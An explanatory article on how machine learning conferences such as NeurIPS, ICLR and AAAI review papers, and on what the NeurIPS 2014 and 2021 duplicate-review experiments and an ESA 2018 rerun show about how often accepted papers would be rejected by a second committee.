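# Flaws in peer review and the evidence that accepted papers would be rejected on a rerun

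## How a conference chooses papers and how a rerun is measured

In peer review, independent researchers judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, most peer review happens at a few large annual conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the conference of AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). The reviewers are volunteers. In recent years, NeurIPS and ICLR have accepted between a quarter and a third of submissions.

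As the field grew after 2010, its members began to ask how far they could trust these decisions. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate groups of reviewers assess the same tenth of its submissions. Both times, one group rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. To interpret this result, readers need to know how a conference reaches a decision and which of several similar-looking percentages the "half" refers to.

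### Why an acceptance matters

In computer science, a conference paper is usually the finished publication, whereas in most other sciences a conference talk previews the journal article that counts. Authors submit a full-length paper and reviewers judge all of it. The published proceedings are the permanent record, and many papers never go on to a journal.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of conferences. Authors at NeurIPS 2021 submitted by May 28 and had their decisions on September 28, whereas a journal can put a paper through repeated rounds of revision with no fixed end. The drawback is that a conference accepts or rejects each paper after one short round of review. Authors whose papers are rejected typically revise them and submit to the next conference.

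In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the program chairs, who run that year's selection, explain what they think review is for. They put sorting signal from noise first, since nobody can read everything the field produces. They also want review to push authors towards more careful work, and to give some assurance to outsiders who must make policy or business decisions based on findings they cannot check themselves. Lastly, institutions use acceptances to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, which is why rejection hurts. They rely on acceptances because the real influence of research often shows only years later, and a hiring committee cannot wait that long.

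An acceptance therefore helps a doctoral student looking for a job a good deal, however well or poorly it reflects the paper's quality. Cortes and Lawrence, the two program chairs who ran the 2014 experiment, urged the field in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) to put less weight on publications at top conferences when assessing individual researchers.

### From upload to decision

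The details vary by conference and year, but NeurIPS is reasonably representative, and its handbook for authors and reviewers describes each step (NeurIPS, 2026).

Authors upload a PDF to OpenReview, the website where the conference runs its reviewing. The main text can be up to nine pages long and must not reveal who wrote it. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the format or anonymity rules without sending it to reviewers. This is called a desk rejection.

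Reviewers then bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids as one input when assigning papers. They keep papers away from anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a relative of an author, a former doctoral adviser, or someone who has written a research article with one of the authors in the past three years. NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in the past, and it bans secret deals between authors and reviewers.

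A paper's committee normally consists of three or four reviewers and one area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. According to the handbook, reviewers who feel unqualified to review a paper should tell the area chair at once.

Each reviewer then summarizes the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The most important rating is the overall score, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The scale has no neutral midpoint, so an undecided reviewer must choose between 3 (borderline reject) and 4 (borderline accept), and NeurIPS asks reviewers to use both sparingly. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reviewer is certain, knows the related work and has checked the mathematics carefully, while a 1 means an educated guess. NeurIPS advises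 area chairs not to rely on the confidence rating, since it "may be more a measure of personality" than of the quality of the review.

The overall scores at this stage are the first-round ratings. In 2026 NeurIPS piloted an extra step here, which the organisers describe in *Refining the Review Cycle*. Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first meta-review, which is a short assessment of the paper in light of the reviews, and tells the authors which objections could change the outcome. Some authors learn that their paper is heading for rejection, others get a list of questions to answer, and a few hear that only small clarifications remain.

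The authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper together, and afterward the reviewers and area chair discuss it without the authors. Reviewers may change their scores throughout, and their last scores are the final ratings.

The area chair now writes a final meta-review and recommends a decision, using judgment rather than a formula. NeurIPS tells area chairs to concentrate on what the reviewers wrote and not to focus too much on the scores. An area chair can overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, but the justification should then be as thorough as a full review. So two committees could in principle give a paper the same scores and still reach different decisions.

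Reviewers need not match the conference's acceptance rate and may recommend rejecting every paper they review, so one area chair's papers can get much harsher reviews than another's. A senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs, goes through the proposed decisions with them so that papers of similar merit are treated alike across the group. This is called calibration. ICLR's senior area chairs do this too, and they discuss and decide borderline papers. The program chairs make the final decisions.

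NeurIPS 2021 had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs, 95 senior area chairs and 4 program chairs, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). On average, each area chair had about 13 submissions and each senior area chair about 96, which left them little time to form an independent view of any one paper.

Other conferences use variations of this process. ICLR holds its discussions in public and lets authors update the manuscript during review. AAAI reviews papers in two phases. According to AAAI, each paper first goes to one senior committee member and three ordinary ones, and the conference can reject it straight away if their verdict is overwhelmingly negative. The second phase concentrates on the papers with a better chance of acceptance.

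### Who knows whose name

In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not learn who reviewed them. This protects a reviewer who criticises a powerful colleague. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers, to try to stop them from favouring famous authors or well-known laboratories.

NeurIPS and ICLR both use double-blind review, but reviewers can still learn who wrote a paper. Authors may post a preprint, a public version of the paper with their names on it, before or during the review. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to search for preprints, but it does not count coming across one by accident as a conflict of interest.

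After the review process, NeurIPS publishes accepted papers with their authors' names and posts the reviews, keeping the reviewers anonymous. Authors can choose whether to make a rejected paper public. ICLR publishes every paper that goes through the whole process, including rejected ones, with the authors' names.

### How fast the load has grown

NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold, from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021. ICLR submissions grew from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to the conference's press fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about double the year before.

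| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | more than 8,000 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 |
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | about 28,000 (whole committee) |

Such totals depend on what the organisers count. In a retrospective, AAAI reports nearly 26,000 submitted papers that each got at least two human reviews, but its description of the first phase covers 22,495. Some submissions probably dropped out before review, and the lower count may leave out special tracks.

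The submission figures for ICLR 2027 are unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) gave 60,000 in a Mastodon post and attached a screenshot of another post, in which Denny Zhou wrote that the conference had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined. A table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 beside the year 2026. That cannot be the count for ICLR 2026, which received 19,525 submissions. It may be the count for ICLR 2027, which took submissions in 2026, or the total for all previous years, which ICLR 2027 exceeded. Either reading implies at least about 56,000 submissions, nearly three times the year before. ICLR expects to announce its decisions on December 16, according to *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a report on the first reviews by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

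Between 2014 and 2021, the number of reviewers at NeurIPS rose about as fast as the number of submissions, so the average reviewer did not have five times as much work. At ICLR in 2026, the number of reviewers grew more slowly than submissions, by 18% compared with 68%, although the conference nearly doubled its area chairs. That year, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026).

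Four reviews is a manageable load. The ICLR 2027 chairs worry more about reviewers' experience. In a field with many more newcomers than experts, a conference can find enough willing reviewers but still lack people who can spot a common flaw in an experiment or tell whether an idea is new. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. These papers add reviewing work without adding a reviewer, which is partly why the chairs capped the number of submissions per author for 2027.

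### Measuring a rerun

In a rerun, a second, independent set of reviewers evaluates the same submissions. Doing this for every paper would be too much work for any conference, so the organisers choose a random sample and send each paper in it to two committees that do not see each other's reviews. Each committee completes the whole review process and recommends accepting or rejecting each paper, and the organisers compare the recommendations.

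Suppose a conference duplicates 100 papers. Each committee accepts 25 of them, and 13 papers are on both lists.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| First committee rejects | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The disagreement rate is the share of all duplicated papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects. Here that is 12 + 12 = 24 papers out of 100, or 24%.

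The flip rate is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejects. The first committee accepted 25 papers and the second rejected 12 of them, so the flip rate is 12/25, or 48%. Some of the literature reports the complement, called "accept precision", which is 52% in this example.

The two numbers give very different impressions of the same table. The committees agreed on 76% of the papers, but other reviewers would have rejected nearly half of the accepted ones. The numbers differ because the disagreement rate is calculated over all the papers, including the 63 that both committees rejected, and such papers are most of the submissions at a selective conference.

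One number converts into the other. Write *a* for the acceptance rate, *d* for the disagreement rate and *f* for the flip rate, and let there be *N* duplicated papers. Each committee accepts *aN* papers. The other committee rejects a share *f* of these, so each committee has *f* × *aN* papers that it alone accepted. With two committees the number of disagreements is 2 × *f* × *aN*. Dividing by *N* gives *d* = 2*af*, and therefore

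*f* = *d* / (2*a*).

The flip rate *f* equals the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate *a*. In the example, 0.24 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.48. Two real committees rarely accept exactly the same number of papers, but the formula still holds if *a* is their average acceptance rate and *f* is calculated over both committees' acceptances combined.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a random baseline, which is the disagreement or flip rate to expect if both committees accepted papers by lottery at the same acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate is 25%, the first committee accepts a paper and the second rejects it with probability 0.25 × 0.75, and the reverse is equally likely, so the committees disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. The baseline flip rate is 75%, because a lottery rejects 75% of the papers the other committee accepted, the same share as for all papers.

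The committees in the example look better than a lottery but far from reliable. Their disagreement rate of 24% is 36% below the baseline of 37.5%, and their flip rate of 48% is also 36% below its baseline of 75%. The percentages match because both the observed flip rate and its baseline are the corresponding disagreement rates divided by 2*a*. Comparing a result with chance therefore gives the same answer on either measure.

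Comparing disagreement rates between conferences with different acceptance rates takes more care, because a very selective conference can have a low rate simply by rejecting nearly everything. If a conference accepted only 5% of papers by lottery, its two committees would disagree on just 9.5% of submissions, but the flip rate would be 95%.

The flip rate is closer to what an author or a hiring committee wants to know, but it is less precise than the disagreement rate because it uses only accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out this weakness in their own data. In the example, the disagreement rate is based on all 100 papers and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The first committee's flip rate is based on 25 papers and has a standard error of about 10 points, so the observed 48% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

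## The 2014 NeurIPS experiment and what became of its papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence designed the 2014 experiment to find out how many decisions would change if different people reviewed the same papers. NeurIPS was then abbreviated NIPS, and several early commentaries use that name in their titles.

### How the organisers set up the rerun

Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 papers at random to be reviewed twice. They randomly divided the 1,474 reviewers into two halves, but split the 92 area chairs by hand so that each half covered the necessary expertise. Each of the 170 papers went to one committee from each half, made up of an area chair and at least three reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence report the results as if each half were a single committee.

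Authors whose papers were duplicated knew about the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. The organisers asked area chairs not to give duplicates special treatment, though Cortes and Lawrence concede that some may have favoured them slightly. The two halves also had the same program chairs, who settled the final decisions with the area chairs in video calls. Sharing program chairs could have made the two halves' decisions slightly more alike.

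The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, so these papers had two chances. Of those that completed the process, 65 (39%) got in, compared with 349 (23%) of the 1,508 other submissions.

### What the two committees decided

Four of the 170 papers did not complete the review process. For the other 166, the decisions were:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
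|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| First committee rejects | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers the first accepted, and the first rejected 22 of the 44 the second accepted. The committees therefore disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. (Cortes and Lawrence give 25.0% in their main text, but their appendix has the right figure.) Of the two committees' 87 acceptances, 43, or 49%, were of papers the other committee rejected.

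A lottery with the same average acceptance rate, 26%, would have given a disagreement rate of about 39% and a flip rate of about 74%. The committees' actual rates were both about a third lower. They agreed on 22 acceptances, about twice as many as expected from a lottery.

The disagreement rate was close to what people had predicted. Before reviewing began, Cortes forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%. About a week before announcing the result, they asked the question on SciCast, a public forecasting platform, where the median forecast was around 30%.

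The sample is too small to pin down the flip rate. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the uncertainty with a simple Bayesian model, in which each paper has one of three outcomes: both committees accept it, exactly one does, or neither does. They started by treating every combination of the three probabilities as equally likely, and then updated on the observed counts of 22, 43 and 101. Finally they drew random samples from the updated distribution and calculated the accept precision for each. If *p*₁ is the probability that both committees accept a paper and *p*₂ the probability that exactly one does, the accept precision is

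2*p*₁ / (2*p*₁ + *p*₂).

The samples averaged 51%, with a two-standard-deviation range of 38% to 64%. The flip rate was therefore probably between 36% and 62%. Even 62% is well below the 74% expected from a lottery, so the experiment is good evidence that the committees did better than chance, but much weaker evidence that they flipped exactly half of the accepted papers.

The committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence trace most of the inconsistency to personal opinion, which they estimate accounts for about half of the variation in reviewers' scores. The correlation between the committees fell while late reviews were coming in and recovered during the discussion. Late reviews were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous, but Cortes and Lawrence had too few duplicated papers to tell whether lateness had made the committees less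 consistent.

### Why early reports said 57% or 60%

Many people associate the experiment with a higher number. Lawrence wrote in *Blogs on the NIPS Experiment* (2015), a list of early reactions, that a post by Eric Price seemed to have done the most to publicize the result. Price, a theoretical computer scientist who had attended the conference, published the post on December 15, 2014, within days of the announcement.

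Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, but not how many papers each had accepted. He assumed that both had kept to the conference's overall acceptance rate of about 22.5%, which would mean 37 or 38 papers each. He split the disagreements between the two committees, which gave 21/37 and 22/38, or about 57% of each committee's acceptances, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 75%. In a footnote he noted that the number of acceptances could vary, but called this a minor effect. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, so the disagreements were a smaller share of their acceptances than he had estimated.

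John Langford, a long-time machine learning blogger, did a similar calculation in *The NIPS experiment*, a post also published in Communications of the ACM. With 26% disagreement and a 22% acceptance rate, the flip rate is 0.26 / (2 × 0.22) = 59%. Langford put it at about 60% and called it "arbitrariness".

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, repeated Price's inferred split in a post also titled *The NIPS Experiment* (2014). It differs from the real one by only six papers:

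| | Both accept | One accepts | Neither accepts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price's inference | 16 | 43 | 107 | 57% |
| Actual result | 22 | 43 | 101 | 49% |
| Lottery at 25% | 10 | 62 | 93 | 75% |

Lawrence explained the mismatch in the notes to a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. The duplicated papers had a higher acceptance rate than the rest of the conference, either by chance or because of some bias in their favour. Counting all 170 papers, 87 of the two committees' 340 decisions were acceptances, or 25.6%, compared with 23.1% for papers outside the experiment. A true rate of 23% would produce about 78 acceptances, give or take 8, so chance alone could explain the difference. But if area chairs lowered the bar for duplicates, a rerun at the normal bar would probably have rejected somewhat more than 49% of the accepted papers, because stricter conferences usually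 have more reversals among their accepted papers.

*Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) used the early flip rate of 60% and the acceptance rate of 22.5% to fit a model called "Reject or Flip a Coin". In this model, a share *x* of submissions meets basic standards such as novelty, clarity and sound methods. Committees accept each of these with probability *y* and reject all the others. The acceptance rate is then *xy* and the flip rate is 1 − *y*. A flip rate of 60% means that *y* is 40%, and *x* is 22.5% / 40%, or 56%. François concluded that the conference should accept close to 56% of submissions, which would bring arbitrariness near zero. This assumes that every committee would recognise the same 56%, which the experiment did not test. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 34% to 83%.

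Price had suggested a similar rule of thumb, in which committees reliably reject half the submissions and toss a fair coin for each of the others. The rule fits the real table even better than it fits the one Price inferred. Both committees would reject 83 of the 166 papers, and each would toss a coin for each of the other 83. That would give about 21 papers accepted by both committees, 21 by only the first, 21 by only the second, and 104 by neither. The actual numbers were 22, 21, 22 and 101.

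Very different models fit the same counts, so a good fit does not show that the model is true. Price also considered the opposite case, in which some papers are certain acceptances and the committees choose at random among the rest. On his figures, 7% of submissions would be certain acceptances, or 30% of the accepted papers. Repeating the calculation with the real table gives about 10% of submissions and 40% of accepted papers. The results are therefore consistent with certain acceptances making up anywhere from none to about two-fifths of the program. Both cases are extremes of what Price called the "messy middle" model, in which some papers are clear acceptances, some are clear rejections, and the choice among the rest is largely random. An intermediate version, with 6% of submissions as clear acceptances and 25% as clear rejections, also fitted his figures.

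### What readers made of it

The result surprised people even though the forecasts had been about right. Price reports that most of those he talked to had expected about 30% of the accepted papers to change, whereas the median SciCast forecaster had expected disagreement on about 30% of all papers. At a 25% acceptance rate, disagreement on 30% of all papers means that 60% of the accepted papers would change, while a change in 30% of the accepted papers means disagreement on only 15% of all papers. People were probably surprised partly because they hadn't worked out how much a familiar level of disagreement would change a short list of accepted papers.

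Langford concluded that reviewing is "mostly arbitrary", since 60% is much closer to the 78% expected from a lottery than to zero. The correction weakens this argument but does not overturn it, because a flip rate of 49% is still closer to the lottery's 74% than to zero. Langford did not think this made the process unfair, since a lottery is also fair in its way, and he hoped the result would console people whose good papers had been rejected.

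The other committee would have accepted only about one in six rejected papers (17.5%). A reader of Langford's post found this reassuring because it meant most rejections would stand. But most would also stand in a lottery, since a selective committee rejects most papers. A lottery would have repeated a rejection 74% of the time, and the real committees did so 82.5% of the time, which is the same one-third improvement on chance, measured here on rejections.

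Fortnow saw nothing wrong with the result. He argued that committees almost always accept the great papers and reject the mediocre ones, then choose by taste among the rest, which are similar in quality. In his view, an accepted author probably had a good paper and some luck. A commenter objected to the proportions, because Price's numbers implied that at most 30% of the accepted papers were certain to get in. The corrected maximum is 40%, which helps Fortnow's case a little, but the counts cannot confirm his main claim because they are equally consistent with no paper being certain to get in.

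In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, argued that papers have different merits that appeal to different people, not a single underlying quality that committees try to measure. He saw a committee's job as putting together a varied and stimulating program. On that view, two committees should produce different programs, and both could be good.

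### Where the rejected papers went

Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data in 2021 and searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research literature, for all 1,264 rejected papers. They counted a match when a paper had a similar title and listed the original contact author. They found 680, of which 427 had appeared at another venue, 177 existed only as preprints on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs online with no sign of publication. The search may have missed the other 584 because their titles or authors had changed too much, or their authors may have given up on them.

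At least a third of the rejected papers were published elsewhere. AAAI took 72, AISTATS (a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics) 57, and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) 33. Another 15 appeared at a later NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence regard all the venues that took more than ten of the papers as top-tier. Deadlines probably affected where authors submitted next, since AAAI's fell six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions and AISTATS's about a month after.

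These numbers do not show that the rejections were mistakes, because authors may have improved their papers in the meantime and the later committees were also inconsistent. But some of the rejected papers became very influential, and the most-cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### Whether scores predicted citations

By then the papers had been gathering citations for seven years, so Cortes and Lawrence could check whether reviewers had given higher scores to the more influential ones. They measured influence as log₁₀(1 + citations), to keep a few famous papers from dominating the result, and adjusted the scores for reviewers who consistently mark high or low.

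Reviewers had given each paper three ratings. The quality score, from 1 to 10, was the main basis for decisions. The impact score was a choice between 2, for work that might have a major impact on part of the community, and 1, for incremental work. The confidence score used the same scale from 1 to 5 as today. For the 414 accepted papers, the results were:

| Rating | Correlation with citations | Correlation between the two committees |
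|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Impact | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The figures in the first column have standard errors of about 0.05, so the quality score had no detectable relation to citations. The other two ratings were related to citations, but only weakly. Confidence, the best predictor of the three, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in log citations.

A reviewer's confidence predicts citations better than the reviewer's opinion of the paper does. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that confidence partly reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers attract more citations. The two committees tended to be confident about the same papers, which supports this explanation, since they would not have agreed in this way if confidence depended only on the reviewer's personality.

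Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, quality scores correlated weakly with citations (r = 0.22, standard error 0.04). They concluded that reviewing at the 2014 conference was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

### Does review spot weak papers better than strong ones?

The comparison of accepted and rejected papers is statistically flawed because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables covers a narrow range. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

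As a rough calculation, suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the conference accepts the top quarter, and that each extra point of score goes with the same proportional gain in citations. The scores of accepted papers are then only about two-thirds as spread out as those of rejected papers, so a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers should come with one of about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05. The narrow range explains a bit less than half of the gap between the two groups, and the rest is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance.

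The calculation leaves out several things. Area chairs did not select strictly by score, so the accepted papers' scores were probably more spread out than it assumes. The 584 untraced papers probably include many of the weakest, and their absence would narrow the range of scores among the rejected papers as well. Both points make the gap harder to explain away. But rejected papers with higher scores may have found another venue sooner and gained citations from the exposure rather than from being better.

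*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) allows a test for the same pattern at another conference, because it compares scores with citation rates for submissions to ICLR 2020. The correlation over all papers was 0.46, according to *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), a shorter version of the same study. Most of that correlation came from the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers, which the study attributes to the publicity of appearing at ICLR. The correlation within each group was much smaller, and nearly the same in both.

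Huang and Zhou (2026) report a more recent test in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, a study mainly about large language models (LLMs) as reviewers. They sampled ICLR 2025 papers evenly across most of the score range, which reduces the problem of narrow ranges. For 126 of these papers, they compared the human reviewers' scores with citations.

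| Conference | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 (*An Open Review of OpenReview*) | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2025, 126 papers (Huang and Zhou) | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The studies measure citations differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Huang and Zhou's figures are also uncertain by about 0.1 either way, and their papers had little time to gather citations. But neither ICLR study found that scores were clearly more informative among rejected papers than among accepted ones.

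Results from ICML 2023 point, if anything, in the opposite direction. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) compared the highest- and lowest-scored papers of each author with several submissions, using final ratings and 16 months of citations. Among accepted papers, the higher-scored ones averaged 25.6 citations and the lower-scored ones 17.6. Among rejected papers, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may take less care over the exact score once they have decided that a paper is below the acceptance threshold. If so, scores would be least informative about weak papers.

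The claim that reviewers' ability to judge papers is lopsided therefore rests mainly on one conference. There is better support for a more modest version, that once a paper's decision is known, its exact score adds only a little information about how many citations it will get. Reviewers also miss some of the most successful papers. ICML had rejected 7 of the 22 submissions in Su and colleagues' data that gained more than 150 citations. The most-cited submission, with 979 citations, was accepted only as a poster and had a lower final rating than its authors' other submissions.

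Citations are a poor measure of quality. They depend on a paper's topic and publicity, and Cortes and Lawrence note that they don't capture its use in industry and public policy. NeurIPS also hadn't asked reviewers to predict citations with the quality score. Its instructions told them to record impact separately, giving the example of a technically strong paper that was unlikely to lead to much further work. The impact score is therefore a fairer test of whether reviewers can foresee influence, and it did somewhat better, at 0.16, even though each reviewer could choose only between two values.

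In *The NeurIPS Experiment*, notes to a 2022 talk, Lawrence compared conference papers to the knives that Sheffield apprentices made to qualify in their trade, some of which are wonderfully intricate but impractical. Lawrence thinks a NeurIPS paper likewise shows that its author has certain technical skills, but not that the work will have much influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found a similar result at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, where reviewers' scores were essentially unrelated to a citation-based measure of how far a paper changed the direction of later work. It offers a similar explanation, suggesting that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, which are partly separate from long-term influence. Its citation data cover only links between ICLR papers, so it misses influence outside the conference.

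### Consistency is not correctness

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating a lower flip rate as the goal. If two committees disagree about a paper, they reason, at least one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. In Langford's more extreme example, a conference runs each paper's file through a hash function, which turns it into a string of binary digits, and accepts the quarter of papers whose strings end in 00. Every rerun would accept the same papers, though the strings have no relation to the papers' merits.

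Of the three ratings from 2014, for example, the two committees agreed most on quality, which had the weakest relation to citations among accepted papers.

Barak would dispute the first step of the argument. If papers have different merits that cannot be ranked on one scale, two committees can disagree without either being wrong. But this would strengthen the conclusion, because a conference would have even less reason to want identical decisions.

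Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since committees will always make some mistakes, it may be better if different committees make different ones. Suppose half of all committees would accept a paper of some unfashionable kind. If its authors are willing to submit it three times, it has an 87.5% chance of getting in somewhere. But if every committee shares the same prejudice against such papers, resubmitting won't help. Resubmitting did work for Price, who had one paper rejected three times before SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, accepted it and named it the best student paper.

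Some reforms that make reviewing better may also make it less consistent. Price thought this was probably true of double-blind review. If reviewers can see the authors' names, they may all favour the same established researchers and so agree more. Barak saw complete agreement as a sign of groupthink, and thought conferences had an advantage over journals because a new committee takes over every time, while a journal's editorial board may stay the same for years.

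Supporters of this argument tend to overlook the drawbacks of resubmission. It helps weak papers as well as unfashionable ones. A paper with a one-in-six chance at each conference has a 42% chance of getting in within three attempts. Each attempt takes the time of several more reviewers and delays the work by months. François points out that arbitrary rejections may hurt junior researchers more than senior ones. The chance that a later committee will accept a paper is little help to a doctoral student who needs a publication this year.

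The argument also applies only to some kinds of inconsistency. Disagreement between reviewers who value different things may protect unusual work, but disagreement because a reviewer misread a proof or skimmed the experiments does not. A flip rate includes both kinds. The best evidence on which kind prevailed in 2014 is a short comment by one of the organisers under Barak's post. The organisers had gone through the disputed papers to see whether the rejecting committee had found a fatal flaw that the accepting committee had missed. They found no such case, and the differences in scores seemed broadly to reflect subjective opinion. This check could not reveal flaws that both committees had missed, or good papers that a careless reviewer had marked down without naming a flaw.

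## Repeats at NeurIPS 2021, at another conference, and in grants and journals

NeurIPS was much larger by 2021, and nobody knew whether its decisions had become more arbitrary as it grew. To find out, that year's program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Researchers had been running similar tests on grants and journals since the early 1980s, and their results help show whether reviewing is less consistent in machine learning than in the rest of science.

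### How the 2021 repeat worked

The organisers again chose about a tenth of the submissions at random, this time 882 papers. They duplicated each one in the reviewing system and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair. An institutional review board, a panel that vets research on people, approved the experiment, according to *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

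This time not even the area chairs knew about the experiment. The organisers told the authors just before releasing the reviews. As in 2014, a paper could get in if either committee wanted it.

### What the two committees decided in 2021

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected from a lottery with the same acceptance rate. Both committees accepted 99 papers, about twice the 46 expected from a lottery, and neither accepted the remaining 580. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of these were for papers the other committee rejected, a flip rate of 50.6%. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

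The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers as the 2014 one, so its estimate is more precise. The flip rate was probably between 45% and 57%, compared with 36% to 62% in 2014.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary, but the 2014 sample was too small to detect a change of ten percentage points in the flip rate. The committees' average scores agreed about as well as in 2014, when their correlation was 0.55. In 2021 it was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

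The figure of 50.6% is easy to misread because it appears in both experiments by coincidence, as the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted in 2014 and the share that the other committee rejected in 2021.

Authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers, and the 23.0% disagreement rate counts all of these as agreements. Without them, the rate is 203/764, or 26.6%. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 25.9% from 2014, when the organisers left out the four papers that did not complete the process. The average acceptance rate of the two committees is then 26% in both years. However, most of the withdrawn papers had presumably received poor reviews from both committees, so leaving them out makes the committees look less consistent than they were. The flip rate is 50.6% either way, because neither committee accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

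The other problem is that some authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with better scores. This made the other copy more likely to be rejected, so the experiment may somewhat overstate how often two committees would disagree if authors replied equally well to both.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed area chairs about the papers on which the committees had disagreed. The area chair considered the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7%. The organisers of the 2014 experiment had likewise found no fatal flaws that one committee had caught and the other had missed. Area chairs were judging their own decisions, though, and few people readily admit that a rival committee did better. Many of the disagreements didn't seem random to the area chairs, because they still thought their own committee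 was right.

Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. These flags rarely coincided, since both committees flagged the same paper in only three cases.

### Why the most selective decisions are the least repeatable

NeurIPS selects a few of its accepted papers for a talk or a shorter "spotlight" presentation. When one committee chose a paper for either, the other committee did not do so 88.8% of the time. Only about 3% of submissions were chosen, so random selection would have given about 97%. This rate was therefore less than a tenth below chance, whereas the equivalent rate for acceptances was about a third below chance. The comparison is rough because it involves only about 50 selections, but it gives little reason to treat a spotlight as a much more reliable mark of quality than an ordinary acceptance.

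Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making NeurIPS more selective would make it more arbitrary. Accepting more papers would lower the flip rate, but mainly because there would be more places, which would lower the flip rate of a lottery too. They found that raising the acceptance rate gained little compared with a lottery that accepted the same share of papers.

### A rerun at an algorithms conference

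The European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA) ran a smaller experiment in 2018 that recorded more about how the committees reached their decisions. Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, chaired the conference's practical track and set up two committees of 12 people. The committees matched in gender, seniority, continent and, as far as possible, research topic (Bast, 2019, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*). Each committee reviewed all 51 submissions, usually with three reviews per paper.

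According to the University of Freiburg, each committee accepted 11 papers, and the conference accepted all 15 that at least one committee had chosen. Both committees therefore chose seven of the same papers. They disagreed on 8 of the 51 papers (16%), compared with 34% expected if they had chosen at random. The flip rate, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected, was 4 of 11 (36%).

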